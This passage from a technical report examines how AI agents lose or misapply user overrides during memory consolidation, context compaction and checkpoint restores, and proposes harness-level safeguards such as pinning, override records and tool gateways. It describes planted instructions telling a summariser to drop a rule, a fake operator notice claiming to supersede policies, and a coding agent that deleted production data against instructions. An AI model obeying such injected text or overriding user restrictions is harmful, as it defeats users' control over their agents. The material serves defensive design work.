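That rewriting works well for a fact with a date but could go wrong for an instruction. OpenAI lists "don't bring up Stan again" among the preferences memory should follow. Rewriting it as "In June, the user asked not to discuss Stan" would be accurate, but the request could look like it no longer applies, and models are worse at recognising a rule when it is phrased as a fact. OpenAI says it improved ChatGPT's ability to apply preferences from past conversations, and it tests this with cases such as a vegetarian asking for meal ideas. It does not promise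 in the announcement that dreaming will keep an explicit decision unchanged.

Users can review and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and say which topics it should raise and when. But the summary is incomplete, and according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI admits that users can't see all of the profile. Someone who finds no mention of weekly summaries therefore can't be certain that the old preference is gone. The older feature kept a list of individual memories, which is easier to check. Users can switch back to that list where the option is available, but switching doesn't delete the chat history in which they expressed the old preference.

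Anthropic's process is easier to inspect, at least for a developer. According to *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for a research preview, a dream takes one memory store and up to 100 past sessions and writes a separate, reorganised store. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries "with the latest value", and adds new insights. The original store stays unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

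Replacing contradicted entries with the latest value should leave the correct preference for the weekly summary, provided the dream includes the June decision. If the agent never saved that decision and the developer selects only sessions from the spring, the result will still contain the old preference, only better organized. The rule can also go wrong when the latest statement was meant to be temporary. A user who has told an agent never to email outside the company may later say "you can email the supplier this once". Treating that as the latest value would replace a permanent restriction with a permission that was meant to apply only once.

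Developers can give the dreaming process instructions of up to 4,096 characters, including which content to preserve unchanged. This is worth doing for overrides, but the model may not follow the instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues made a similar request in their compaction experiment, and the model still lost almost half of the safety rules in one round. Dreaming doesn't have the same need to halve the text, so it may preserve more, but Anthropic's documentation contains no guarantee that it will preserve explicit user decisions.

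Anthropic lets developers replace the original store with the new one or attach both. If both are attached, the agent can read the corrected entry in one and the outdated entry in the other, which recreates the problem of append-only memory. If a dream fails or someone cancels it, the partly written store remains, and an agent given that store by mistake could miss overrides that the dream had not yet copied.

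The service does have tools for tracing and limiting such changes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that identifies the agent and session behind each memory, a way to restore earlier versions, and stores that an agent can read but not edit. A developer could use the log to find when the June decision disappeared. But restoring an earlier version carries the same danger as restoring a checkpoint.

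### What Anthropic found about good and bad notes

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports experiments on what agents choose to remember. 박's Korean-language account, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), explains that the report distinguishes four layers of memory: the original transcripts, notes the agent selects from them, pages that organise the notes by subject, and a short text loaded at the start of every session. If an override exists only in the transcripts, the agent must search them to find it.

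One experiment gave Claude a series of questions about a database, each in a new session. After answering, Claude received the correct answer and could save notes for later sessions. Memory raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838, which is a strong case for having a memory store. The quality of the notes varied by model. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account, reports that the older Sonnet 4.6 saved only unchecked guesses, whereas Opus 5 saved rules it had confirmed, along with earlier answers and warnings about traps.

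Another experiment used the video game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7 saved notes on almost everything, producing 413 files in 10,000 steps, and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans, strategies and confirmed rules, and earned four badges. The newer model is also better at the game, so the difference doesn't prove that keeping fewer notes helped. But many of the 413 files soon became outdated, and Sonnet 3.7 spent much of its later effort searching through them.

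In the game, Claude also recorded a building's position wrongly, trusted the note, and kept falling into the same trap. A dream compared the note with the transcript and corrected it, after which Claude got through that part of the game. The same comparison could recover a user's decision that the agent had failed to save. It is less conclusive for preferences, which can change, unlike the building's position. The transcripts contain sincere statements both for and against the weekly summary, and the process has to establish which one is in force. That depends on when the user made each statement and whether they meant it to last.

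杨 also reports that loading too much memory at the start of a session makes Claude worse at following instructions, so a designer can't protect overrides by loading the entire memory store every time.

### A field better at gathering than at letting go

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, on agents whose behaviour depends on information saved from earlier interactions. It classified each work by what it studied and found that the literature concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving this information than on "governing, recovering, or relinquishing it". It calls checking an entry before saving it "the missing gate" and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

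The survey covers only selected research, and its results depend on how the researchers classified each work. It also measures what people publish, not how products behave, and Dreaming shows that companies have begun to work on correcting memories. Still, the finding fits Bronsdon's view that most products save and find memories reasonably well but have the most trouble keeping them correct. Two weeks after Bronsdon first gave an agent lasting memory, the agent reported that a vendor's approval was still pending, although Bronsdon had cleared it a week earlier.

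Ding and colleagues also propose conditions that a memory system should preserve as information moves through it. One is that deleting an entry should also delete what the system derived from it. For the weekly summary, that means correcting the March note and any profile, subject page or scheduled job based on it. Another is that an entry's scope should not grow, so a preference about one email should not become a preference about all email.

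### Remembering an override too well

A store that never loses an override also keeps mistaken and expired ones. The forgotten rule about peer-reviewed papers did damage because the memory preserved it. An agent that takes "not this week" to mean "never again" can carry the error through every restart, and a background process may copy it into a profile where it looks like an established fact. The danger is greater for permissions. Ding and colleagues give the example of a saved credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse.

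TEPA retires any memory entry that keeps leading to failure. That is sensible for a rule about which tool works, but it could be dangerous for a restriction. An agent forbidden to email outside the company will fail at every task that needs an outside email. If the memory system counts those as failures of the rule, it will retire the restriction because it is working. TEPA can also return an archived entry to use when new results support it. This helps when an old tool starts working again, but it could also restart a weekly email the user had stopped, just because the user opened three old summaries to look up a figure.

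It is better to distinguish what the user stated from what the agent inferred. An agent can revise its own inferences freely, let them expire when nothing confirms them, and drop them as soon as the user contradicts them. It should not let an inference replace a stated decision, however much evidence has accumulated. If the user keeps opening old summaries, the agent can ask whether to resume sending them. For decisions that the user stated and has since forgotten, the periodic review proposed earlier is more useful than any improvement in memory, because the store contains no sign that the user has changed their mind.

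## Keeping the override in front of the model

Most remedies for compaction make the harness, rather than the summariser, responsible for preserving the override. The harness stores the rule where compaction doesn't affect it, or copies it back into the model's input afterwards. The methods differ mainly in whether the user, a program or another model has to recognise that a sentence is a rule.

### Places that compaction leaves alone

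The easiest method is to store the rule in text that the harness reloads automatically. Anthropic says that after compaction, Claude Code reloads the system prompt, the main CLAUDE.md files, auto memory and the names of connected tools. This text takes up space in every request. In Anthropic's example session, the project's CLAUDE.md uses 1,800 tokens of a 200,000-token window, or just under 1%.

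Other instruction files are less safe. Compaction summarises away CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, along with the file-specific rules mentioned in the first section. If such a rule needs to persist, Anthropic advises removing its path limit or moving it to the CLAUDE.md in the project's root folder. Skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of job, return after compaction if the agent has already used them. But Claude Code drops the oldest skills when the total is too large and keeps only the beginning of long ones, so a prohibition on the last line of a long skill may disappear.

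Claude Code also rereads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file exceeds 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its path. A rule that the agent found in a project document therefore returns only if the document is within that limit and among the five most recently modified. Subagents don't receive the main session's auto memory, and the built-in Explore and Plan subagents also skip CLAUDE.md.

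Codex rebuilds its developer messages from the current settings and keeps the user's newest messages, so a changed setting is better protected than an instruction typed long ago. In OpenClaw, a rule saved in MEMORY.md stays intact on disk, but a builder should confirm that the installed version puts the file back into the model's input after compaction, not only when a session starts.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) replayed 1,996 recorded moments from agents built with two frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, while varying where a policy was stored and how much other text was added. A policy in the protected system area stayed in the context no matter how much text the test added. When the policy was stored as an ordinary early message, AutoGen's token-limited context dropped it once the other text would fill three-quarters of the available space, and OpenHands' rolling context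 dropped it once that text would fill all of the space. The original sessions never used more than about 11% of the space, so the replay doesn't show how often contexts become full enough to lose a policy.

Keeping the oldest message during compaction is a crude version of the same idea. Chen found no violations with a compactor that did this, and a 38% violation rate with one that kept only the most recent messages. However, the rule always came first in Chen's sessions, and a real user may not think of a prohibition until message 80.

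The main weakness of relying on location is that somebody has to move the rule to the protected place, and users usually give overrides in chat, in the middle of a task. The protected place may also have the wrong scope. A project's CLAUDE.md applies to the whole team, so a rule there such as "don't touch the payments folder today" would restrict colleagues who never agreed to it, and would still apply tomorrow.

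### Pinning

Pinning gives a rule from the conversation the same protection without moving it to a shared file. In Chen's version, the harness copies the rule into a separate buffer, excludes that buffer from compaction, and reinserts the exact words after each compaction. It also checks that the new input still contains the rule's meaning.

None of the seven models Chen tested broke a pinned rule after compaction, even when an attacker had planted instructions for the summariser to omit it. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. A hundred rules of that length would take about 4,700 tokens, which would fit in a large context window, although a model may give less attention to each of them. In one test, Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 irrelevant ones and still saw no violations.

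A reminder that appears after every compaction might make an agent refuse too much, so Chen gave three models permitted versions of the same actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. The agents completed 99% of these actions when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was merely present in an uncompacted conversation. The test had only 84 episodes in each condition, but it showed no sign that pinning makes agents overcautious.

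Pinning works only for rules that the harness can quote, such as "Never email outside the company." A user who rejects three drafts because each names a client may well want the agent to stop naming clients, but the harness has no sentence to copy.

Pinning can also fail when later text claims the authority to lift the rule. When Chen added a fake operator notice that claimed to supersede the pinned policies to the recent conversation, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rule as impossible to override from the conversation reduced this to 10%. With 60 episodes in each condition, that is a fall from about ten violations to six, so the label may have helped less than it seems.

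The label would also be wrong for most user overrides, because the user must be able to lift their own rule by typing in the same conversation. The harness can distinguish user messages from tool output, and it should do so instead of relying on the model to judge whether a notice sounds genuine. Chen similarly concludes that an operator's authority has to come through a trusted channel outside the text.

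### An extractor that keeps a list

Rules still have to be identified before they can be pinned. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, to check each user message for standing instructions and add any it found to a list. After compaction, the harness attaches the list to the end of the summary. This requires no changes to the compactor or the agent's main model.

The table shows the results. The figures for ordinary summaries are averages over several compactors. To measure compliance, the researchers asked a model to choose between two answers, only one of which respected the instruction.

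| Type of conversation | Instructions in the summary | Instructions on the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with tools | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Long research tasks | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Ordinary chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

With two answers to choose from, a model that ignored the instruction could comply about half the time by chance, so 54% means the instruction had almost no effect. Placing the right instruction directly before the question, which is about the best any such method could do, gave between 94.4% and 98.4% compliance, and the list came close to that.

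Improving the compactor's prompt helped much less. Telling the compactor to look for such instructions raised retention, but it stayed below 40% in ordinary chat. The small model probably does better because it answers one question about one short message, whereas a compactor has to find the instruction among 100,000 tokens and also summarise the task. The extractor is also fast, taking at most 13 seconds to process a chat with about 257 user messages, or roughly 0.05 seconds a message.

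These results probably overstate how well the extractor would do with real users, because the test instructions began by default with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognise. The retention figures also leave out the ordinary remarks that the extractor added to its list by mistake, and a list full of those would restrict the agent in ways the user never intended.

If the extractor reads only user messages, an email or web page can't add a rule to the list, which blocks one route for an attacker. But the list will also leave out any rule that the agent read in a file. And if the user replies "never do that again", the extractor needs the agent's previous action to identify what "that" was.

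### Why the list must do more than grow

As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor appends each instruction to the list. This works for a test with one instruction per conversation, but real users change their minds. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a computer and sends three messages over an afternoon.

| User's message | List that only grows | List that handles scope and withdrawal |
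|---|---|---|
| "Don't delete anything." | Don't delete anything. | No deletion anywhere, until the user withdraws this. |
| "OK, you can delete what's in Downloads." | Don't delete anything. You can delete what's in Downloads. | No deletion anywhere, until the user withdraws this. Exception: files in Downloads, for this task only. |
| "Actually, leave Downloads alone too." | All three sentences. | No deletion anywhere, until the user withdraws this. |

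After the second message, the growing list contains two sentences that conflict if read literally. Most models would probably treat the second as an exception to the first. But a model could also take it as a sign that the user is now less worried about deletion in general, or obey the first and refuse to touch Downloads. After every compaction, the harness would show the model both sentences again without the conversation that made their meaning obvious.

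Missing a message can be worse than misreading one. An extractor that looks for constraints may skip the second message because it grants a permission. The list then contains a permanent ban, so the agent refuses to do something the user has allowed. If the extractor catches the second message but misses the third, the list keeps restoring a permission the user has withdrawn. If the extractor has an independent 90% chance of catching each message, its chance of catching all three is 0.9³, or about 73%.

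The user may also never send the third message. If they finish tidying and forget about the permission, the growing list will still allow deletion in Downloads when the next task begins. The permission should have ended with the first task, but the sentence the extractor copied didn't limit it to that task.

To avoid this, the extractor needs to receive the current list with each new message, so that it can add an entry, attach an exception to an existing one, or end one. It might then end the wrong entry. Wrongly lifting a restriction can do more harm than wrongly ending a permission, so the extractor could end a permission as soon as the user seems to withdraw it, but should get the user's confirmation before lifting a restriction if the wording is unclear. The harness should also instruct the model to follow the list where it conflicts with the summary, which may still mention that the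 user allowed deletions.

### Sorting content by how much change it can bear

An extractor separates rules from everything else. Zerhoudi and colleagues propose Knowledge Triage, a method that divides the contents of an agent's knowledge base into five types and compresses each differently.

| Type | Example | Treatment during compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | "Never prescribe contraindicated drugs" | Keep unchanged |
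| Procedure | A command to run before merging code | Keep unchanged |
| Belief | The server uses a particular interface | Shorten |
| Preference | "Use 2-space indentation" | Shorten |
| Past event | "Refactored auth module yesterday" | Reduce to a placeholder |

A classifier labels each item once, before any compaction. Ordinary code then applies the treatments and checks that every constraint is in the result. The code restores any constraint that is missing, and marks the output as unsafe if the constraints and procedures don't fit.

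When the researchers halved agents' configuration files, Knowledge Triage kept every constraint, and when they cut the files to a tenth, it kept 80%. The best ordinary compactor kept 53% and 24%, respectively. After five successive halvings, Knowledge Triage still had 96% of the constraints. It made room for them by dropping other content, keeping only about half of the beliefs and preferences in a single halving.

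The perfect score overstates how well the method works, because it counts only the constraints that the classifier had labelled. The code copies those unchanged, so it can hardly lose them while there is room. GPT-5.4-mini found 88% of the constraints that an independent annotator labelled in 200 items. Multiplying that rate by the share of labelled constraints kept suggests that the method would keep roughly 88% of the real constraints at half length and 70% at a tenth.

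The researchers' preferred classifier catches more of the rules phrased as facts by asking whether removing an item could make some action unsafe. It recognised 90% of such rules, up from 62%, and took 0.88 seconds per item rather than 0.67. But forgetting "don't email the client this week" wouldn't put anyone in danger, so the classifier might label it a preference, which the compactor may then shorten or merge. Developers who adopt this method should put explicit user decisions in the protected group, whatever their subject.

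In a test with 200 medical scenarios, agents chose correctly in 97% of cases with Knowledge Triage, 92.5% with a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 98% with only the first part of the text. The test therefore doesn't show that Knowledge Triage is better than the much simpler method of cutting the text off. In an airline customer-service test, agents succeeded at 26.5% of tasks with Knowledge Triage and 15.4% with simple cutting, and Knowledge Triage used slightly less text.

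The same labels help when a harness searches a memory store. A search by similarity can miss a relevant prohibition, as with the cancelled weekly summary. Zerhoudi and colleagues first retrieve every constraint that covers the task's topic, then fill the remaining results by similarity. The first 20 results contained 96% of the relevant constraints, compared with 67% without the topic step. The method depends on correct topic labels.

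### Stopping when the rules don't fit

Pinned rules may eventually outgrow the space the harness has reserved for them. Santos-Grueiro's design addresses this case. Chen cites it as SafeContext, and Santos-Grueiro calls it ControlCapsule in the current paper.

The design keeps policies in a registry outside the conversation and divides the context window into a part for policies and a part for everything else. Before each call to the model, the harness works out which policies could apply to any action the agent might take and loads those first. If they don't all fit, the harness must split the task, obtain more space, ask a person, or block actions outside the system, rather than shorten the policies. Documents and tool results then share the remaining space.

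Santos-Grueiro tested several designs in 48 cases, many of which had too little room for the policies. When the harness inserted the exact text of the applicable policies without checking that they fitted, the agent worked from an incomplete set in 25 cases. Allowing more room reduced that number to 20. With the check added, the harness stopped in those 25 cases, so the agent never worked from an incomplete set.

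ControlCapsule also never continued with an incomplete set, but its compact version stopped in 27 cases because its formatting took up extra space. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims no measured advantage over copying the exact text and checking that it fits. This simpler method should be enough for a personal agent with a dozen overrides. The fuller design might be worthwhile in an organisation, where hundreds of policies from different people may apply to different customers.

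Stopping this way can leave an unattended agent idle all night because its rules were 50 tokens too long. The harness should therefore warn the user as the reserved space fills up and suggest which old entries to review.

### Checking the summary during compaction

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method for checking whether an agent can still work properly from a summary of its history. TRACE runs the agent from the same point in a task several times with the full history and several times with only the summary. It then counts how many more actions fail or repeat earlier work with the summary than with the full history.

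TRACE uses these counts to improve the compactor's prompt before deployment. The researchers produced three summaries for each of 12 compactions and showed a model the best and worst in each set. The model wrote five new prompts, and the researchers kept the one that helped the agent complete the most tasks in both of two attempts. On tasks in simulated apps, the agent completed 59.5% in both attempts with OpenClaw's prompt and 67.3% with the new one. Without compaction, it completed 77.4%. The testing happens once, so the improved prompt needs no extra model calls in daily use.

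A follow-up study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), applied a similar comparison to 197 compactions. Most made the agent take a few more steps, but only 11 reduced its chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. A compactor that does well on average can therefore occasionally produce a summary that ruins the task, which is a reason to check every summary as well as the prompt.

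Neither method tests whether a user's override survived. An agent that has forgotten "don't delete anything" can delete a file on the first attempt, without errors or repetition, and TRACE would count nothing wrong. TRACE might even rate a summary that omits the instruction higher, because an agent without restrictions meets fewer obstacles. A developer could add forbidden actions to the count, but would need a list of what the user had forbidden, and could simply insert that list into the agent's context instead.

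*Slipstream* (2026) describes an agent that keeps working from its full history while a compactor summarizes that history. A judge then compares the summary with what the agent did in the meantime, and either accepts the summary or returns a diagnosis for correcting it. This should catch missing information that the agent needed in those few steps. But if the summary omits a ban on emailing a client, and the ban doesn't matter until next week, nothing the agent did in those steps would reveal the omission.

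For explicit overrides, a direct comparison is better. The harness already holds the list, so after each compaction it can check that every current entry appears word for word in the new input. This takes almost no time and doesn't depend on the agent happening to need the rule.

### Training the model to remember

Developers can also train models to keep track of instructions better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained for this ability stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was or compare it with pinning.

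The finding is most relevant to rules that are still in the input but no longer affect what the model does, because copying the text back in adds little. Such training might also teach a model to write better summaries, but OpenAI doesn't report testing that. Most people who build agents use somebody else's model, so they can choose one with this training but can't do the training themselves.

### A retained rule can still be disobeyed

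All these methods put text in front of a model, and the model may act against it. Anthropic notes that Claude follows instructions more consistently when they are specific and concise, which is a reason to pin "don't delete files" rather than a paragraph about being careful. But even a short rule can fail. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule didn't prevent every deletion.

Agents also often behave well without the rule. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 simulated tasks, and no agent proposed an unsafe action, even in the 20 where the policy was missing or damaged. The tool descriptions contained hints about what was allowed, which may explain the result. A developer therefore can't infer from good behaviour after compaction that the rule is still in the input, or from the rule's presence that the agent will obey it.

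Even the extractor's best compliance rate, 96.3%, would mean about one violation in every 27 occasions. That is too often when an action can't be undone, so the harness has to refuse the action whatever the model outputs.

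## Recording the override and enforcing it outside the model

To refuse an action, the harness needs the user's decision in a form that a program can check. An override record is a structured entry, kept outside the conversation, that contains the user's decision, where it applies and when it ends. A chat message isn't enough, because software can't easily work out from "stop sending the weekly summary" which job the user means or whether it may run again next month.

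### What the record contains

The table shows a record for a user who has cancelled an email that the agent used to send every Friday.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | "Stop sending the weekly summary" | Lets anyone check how the harness interpreted the request |
| Action covered | Running the job weekly-summary | Gives a program something exact to compare |
| Scope | Every run, including retries and catch-up runs, for all recipients | Keeps the override from covering too little or too much |
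| Author | The account owner, in a signed-in chat | Separates the user's decision from text in an email or a note by the agent |
| Time | June 9, 2026, 10:02 UTC | Helps people reconstruct events later |
| Expiry | None | Shows that the user set no end date, which a blank field would leave unclear |
| Who may lift it | The account owner or an administrator | Lets the harness refuse anyone else |
| Version | 218, replacing 190 | Shows which of two entries is newer |

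The model usually fills in the other fields from the user's words, and it may pick the wrong job. The harness should show the user the result, for example "I've cancelled the Friday job weekly-summary for all recipients." It can apply a restriction while the user checks this, but it should wait for the user to agree before applying a permission.

*Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for people who supervise teams of robots. The record has fixed fields for the kind of override, what it applies to, a one-sentence summary, the creation time and, for some overrides, the number of planning rounds left. The software rejects an incomplete record before the model receives it. The model can read the records but can't add, change or delete them. A newer record replaces an older one of the same kind for the same robot or task.

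The design also shows how easily expiry can go wrong. In one passage, a constraint lasts until the supervisor lifts it, but the published algorithm also deletes it when the affected job is complete. A programmer who followed the algorithm would end some "never" rules early.

Tran and colleagues tested the records on nine models in simulated robot tasks. When one task was impossible to reach, the records helped all four models that had scored zero without them and made no difference to the other five. When an urgent task appeared late, six models improved, but two fell from 80% success to 17% and 0%. The comparison group never received the information in any form, so the results don't establish whether a structured record works better than a plain sentence. The records also reached the models only as text in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test the stronger argument for structured records,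 which is that a program can act on them without the model.

Recording who issued an override matters most when several people can give permission. Suppose a manager and a finance director each allow an agent to export a report, and the manager then withdraws permission. The agent may still export the report, because the director's permission stands. If only the manager had allowed it, the agent would have to stop. A harness that had stored only "export allowed" couldn't distinguish these cases.

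*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of cases like these and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. With an exact ledger of who had granted what, Qwen got 94 of 96 pairs right and Gemma got 88. With memory that the models had written themselves as events arrived, Qwen got 57 and Gemma got 61. The exact ledger always fitted within the space allowed for memory, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the difference. Ordinary code, not the model, should keep this ledger.

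### Five requirements

A record of the override protects the user only if the software around it follows some rules. The table lists each rule with a failure that a tester could look for.

| Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The harness saves the record before the agent confirms it | The agent replies "Done", the process crashes, and the record is missing after the restart |
| No checkpoint, summary, job or update can replace a newer record with an older one | Restoring Monday's job list revives a job that the user cancelled on Tuesday |
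| Removing a job, permission or override leaves a deletion marker | An old backup restores the item as if it were new |
| Only an authorised person can lift a restriction | The agent lifts it because an email told it to |
| If the harness can't read the records, it stops the actions they might cover | The agent keeps sending email while the record store is down |

### Saving, numbering and deleting

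Many databases use write-ahead logging to keep changes safe through a crash. According to Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, the database first writes a description of each change to permanent storage, and only then changes its data files. After a crash, it reads the log and redoes any change that hadn't reached the files.

An override record can serve as that log. The harness saves the record, cancels the job, and then lets the agent confirm. If the process crashes after saving the record but before cancelling the job, the harness finds the record when it next starts and cancels the job.

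A decision must be on disk before it counts as saved. Shaw (2026) demonstrated this in *No Decision Without a Record* with a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and saves each decision before answering. Shaw ran it 70 times while crashing, freezing or disconnecting its parts, and across 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received was in the record. Shaw then switched the database to a faster setting that reports a change as saved slightly before it reaches the disk. In five runs with a database crash, the service lost seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one lost in every run. The tests didn't include a power failure, which could expose losses in the disk itself.

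Conversely, the service can record a decision but never deliver an answer, which happened 287 times in Shaw's main tests. With an override, the job is then cancelled, but the user sees no confirmation and probably asks again. The repeated request does no harm if the harness detects that the job is already cancelled and confirms this to the user.

Version numbers prevent old data from replacing new data. In the example, the store numbers every change from one counter. Suppose the agent loads the weekly job when its latest entry is number 190 and starts to change the subject line. The user then cancels the job, which creates entry 218. When the agent tries to write the whole job back, including the old value "enabled", it has to give the number of the entry it started from. The store refuses the write because 190 is no longer the latest entry for that job.

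A counter is more reliable than timestamps for ordering a user's decisions. If a phone's clock is five minutes slow, a decision the user makes there could appear older than one they made four minutes earlier on a laptop.

Restoring the whole store from a backup also restores the old counter, so nothing inside the store shows that entries are missing. Shaw found the same problem with a hash chain, a log in which each entry includes a code computed from the one before. Changing an old entry breaks the chain, but losing the newest entries only shortens it, and all the chains that had lost decisions still passed verification. The harness should keep a copy of the latest number somewhere that a restore doesn't overwrite, and update it before the agent confirms an override. After a restore, the store has to continue counting from above that number, or a new entry could get the same number as a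 lost one.

Deletion needs a record as well. Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* explains why, using the example of a database that keeps copies of an item on three machines. One machine is offline when a user deletes the item, and the other two simply erase it. When the third comes back online, the database's repair process copies the item back to the other two. Cassandra calls the restored item a zombie. To prevent this, the database stores a timestamped deletion marker and ignores any value older than the marker.

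By default, Cassandra may discard a marker after ten days. A machine that has been offline for longer can then bring the deleted item back. An old backup of an agent's job list poses a similar risk, so a product that can restore backups up to 90 days old should keep its markers for at least 90 days. A marker needs only the item's identifier and version number, so it takes up little space and doesn't preserve content that the user may have deleted for privacy.

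A marker is useful only if the software checks it whenever it reads the data. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five agent memory systems an old policy and its replacement. Two of them, one of which needed a non-default setting, marked the old policy as revoked but still returned it and ranked it above the new one. The agent received the text without the marker. In 43% of 1,620 trials across these two systems, agents took the unsafe action that the old policy allowed. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced this to 37%. When the software filtered out revoked entries before the agent read anything, agents took no unsafe actions.

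The filter works only if the old entry is marked as ended. When Shen and colleagues described the policy change in ordinary prose and left each system to interpret it, three of the five never recorded that the old policy had ended. The harness should write the marker itself when the user cancels something.

### One cancelled email, with and without the rules

Suppose the harness backs up its data early on Monday, June 8. The backup contains the weekly job, which is switched on and has version number 190. The store's counter is at 205. On Tuesday the user cancels the job, which creates entry 218. The next email is due on Friday at 9:00.

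| What goes wrong | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The process crashes just after the agent replies "Done" | The agent had changed the job only in working memory. The restart loads the old job, and the email goes out on Friday. | Entry 218 was on disk before the reply. The harness finds it at the restart and cancels the job. |
| The process crashes just before the reply | The user can't tell whether the job is cancelled. | Entry 218 is on disk. If the user asks again, the agent confirms that the job is cancelled. |
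| An operator restores Monday's job list | The list shows the job as switched on, and the email goes out. | The scheduler compares 190 with the deletion marker, 218, and discards the job. |
| An operator restores all of Monday's data, including the override records | The email goes out. | The store's counter is at 205, but the separate copy is at 218. The harness holds all outgoing email and alerts the user. |

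In the last case, the harness can detect that 13 changes are missing but not what they were. It could ask the user to repeat any recent decisions, but people forget, and some of the missing changes may have come from somebody else. Copying each override record and its number to a second place would be better, because the harness could then replay all 13 changes without the user's help. Override records are short, so the copies would take up very little space.

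The rules don't stop the agent from writing a similar email as part of another task, because the record covers a particular job. If the user never wants the team to receive sales figures by email, the override has to cover sending those figures, which is harder for a program to recognise.

### Resuming in order

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents, and found no general way of checking, during a restore, whether everything outside the checkpoint was still as the agent had left it. In one example, an agent saves a list of current employees who may receive sensitive documents. One of them leaves the company, but the agent goes back to its saved state and sends them the next document.

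Restoring only part of the state can cause trouble too. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore their files, the task history or both. Someone could restore a history in which tests had passed, along with files from before the fix that made them pass.

A harness can avoid acting on old permissions by starting with the agent's tools switched off and the scheduler paused. It then takes these steps:

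1. Load the override records and compare the store's counter with the copy kept elsewhere.
2. Compare the records with current permissions. If a permission has expired or the user has withdrawn it, leave it off, even if the checkpoint shows it as active.
3. Cancel any queued job that an override forbids, and hold any job that might conflict with one.
4. Restore access to the tools that the agent may still use.
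5. Tell the user which overrides are in force, which jobs are on hold, and what the harness couldn't confirm.

The order matters most for the third and fourth steps. If the harness restores the tools first, a queued email can go out before anything checks it. If the record of the agent's assignment is missing or its approval has expired, Zava recommends that the platform return "blocked", with the reason and the last confirmed step, so that the agent doesn't have to start over.

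*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that context can inform a decision without granting permission. A summary written by the agent therefore should not determine what the agent is allowed to do.

If a user approves a single payment, the agent makes it, and the harness then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the approval looks unused. Ding and colleagues warn that recovery can bring back used-up authority this way. The harness should mark a one-time permission as used before it releases the action, and exclude that mark from rollbacks. If the harness crashes between marking the permission and releasing the action, the agent has to check whether the payment went through before asking again.

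Text that the harness has removed can still affect what the agent does next. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes model servers that kept cached computations from work the agent had abandoned. In 25 of 63 audited cases, this changed a protected decision, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. The problem occurs only if the server session continues through the rollback, so starting a new session should prevent it.

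### Refusing the action in code

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, sorts rules for AI systems by how precisely people define them and how firmly the software enforces them. Enforcement is hard if a program applies the rule the same way every time, and soft if it relies on a model. Baracaldo uses "Pretty Please" to mean putting a precise rule in a prompt and hoping the model obeys, even though a hard check was available. One example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production data after clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo doesn't object to guiding an agent with a prompt, as long as nobody mistakes the prompt for enforcement.

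The framework has the same structure as conventional access control. An enforcement point intercepts each action, a decision point determines whether to allow it, and a separate store holds the rules. For an agent, the enforcement point can be a tool gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. When the agent tries to send an email, the gateway holds the request while the decision point checks the override records, then forwards or refuses it. Because the rules are stored separately from the agent, the user can change one without modifying the agent.

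Choi and colleagues compared such a gate with a system that only advised the agent. In 128 trials of each, the agent attempted eight unauthorised actions. The advisory system let all eight through, while the gate blocked them all without improving the agent's judgement.

The rule "Never email outside the company" suits this method. The gateway reads every address in the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields and blocks the message if any is outside the company's domain. It also has to expand mailing lists, which may include outsiders. Code can't check "be tactful" this way, because no list of words separates tactful messages from tactless ones. The table shows some cases in between.

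| Override | What a program can check | Suitable enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| "Never email outside the company" | Recipients' addresses | The gateway refuses |
| "Don't touch the payments folder" | File paths | A deny rule, and an operating-system limit on what the agent's programs can open |
| "Don't email outsiders after reading client files" | Addresses, and what the agent has read | The gateway refuses, using a log of earlier steps |
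| "Be tactful" | Only whether someone has approved the draft | A prompt, with the user approving important messages |

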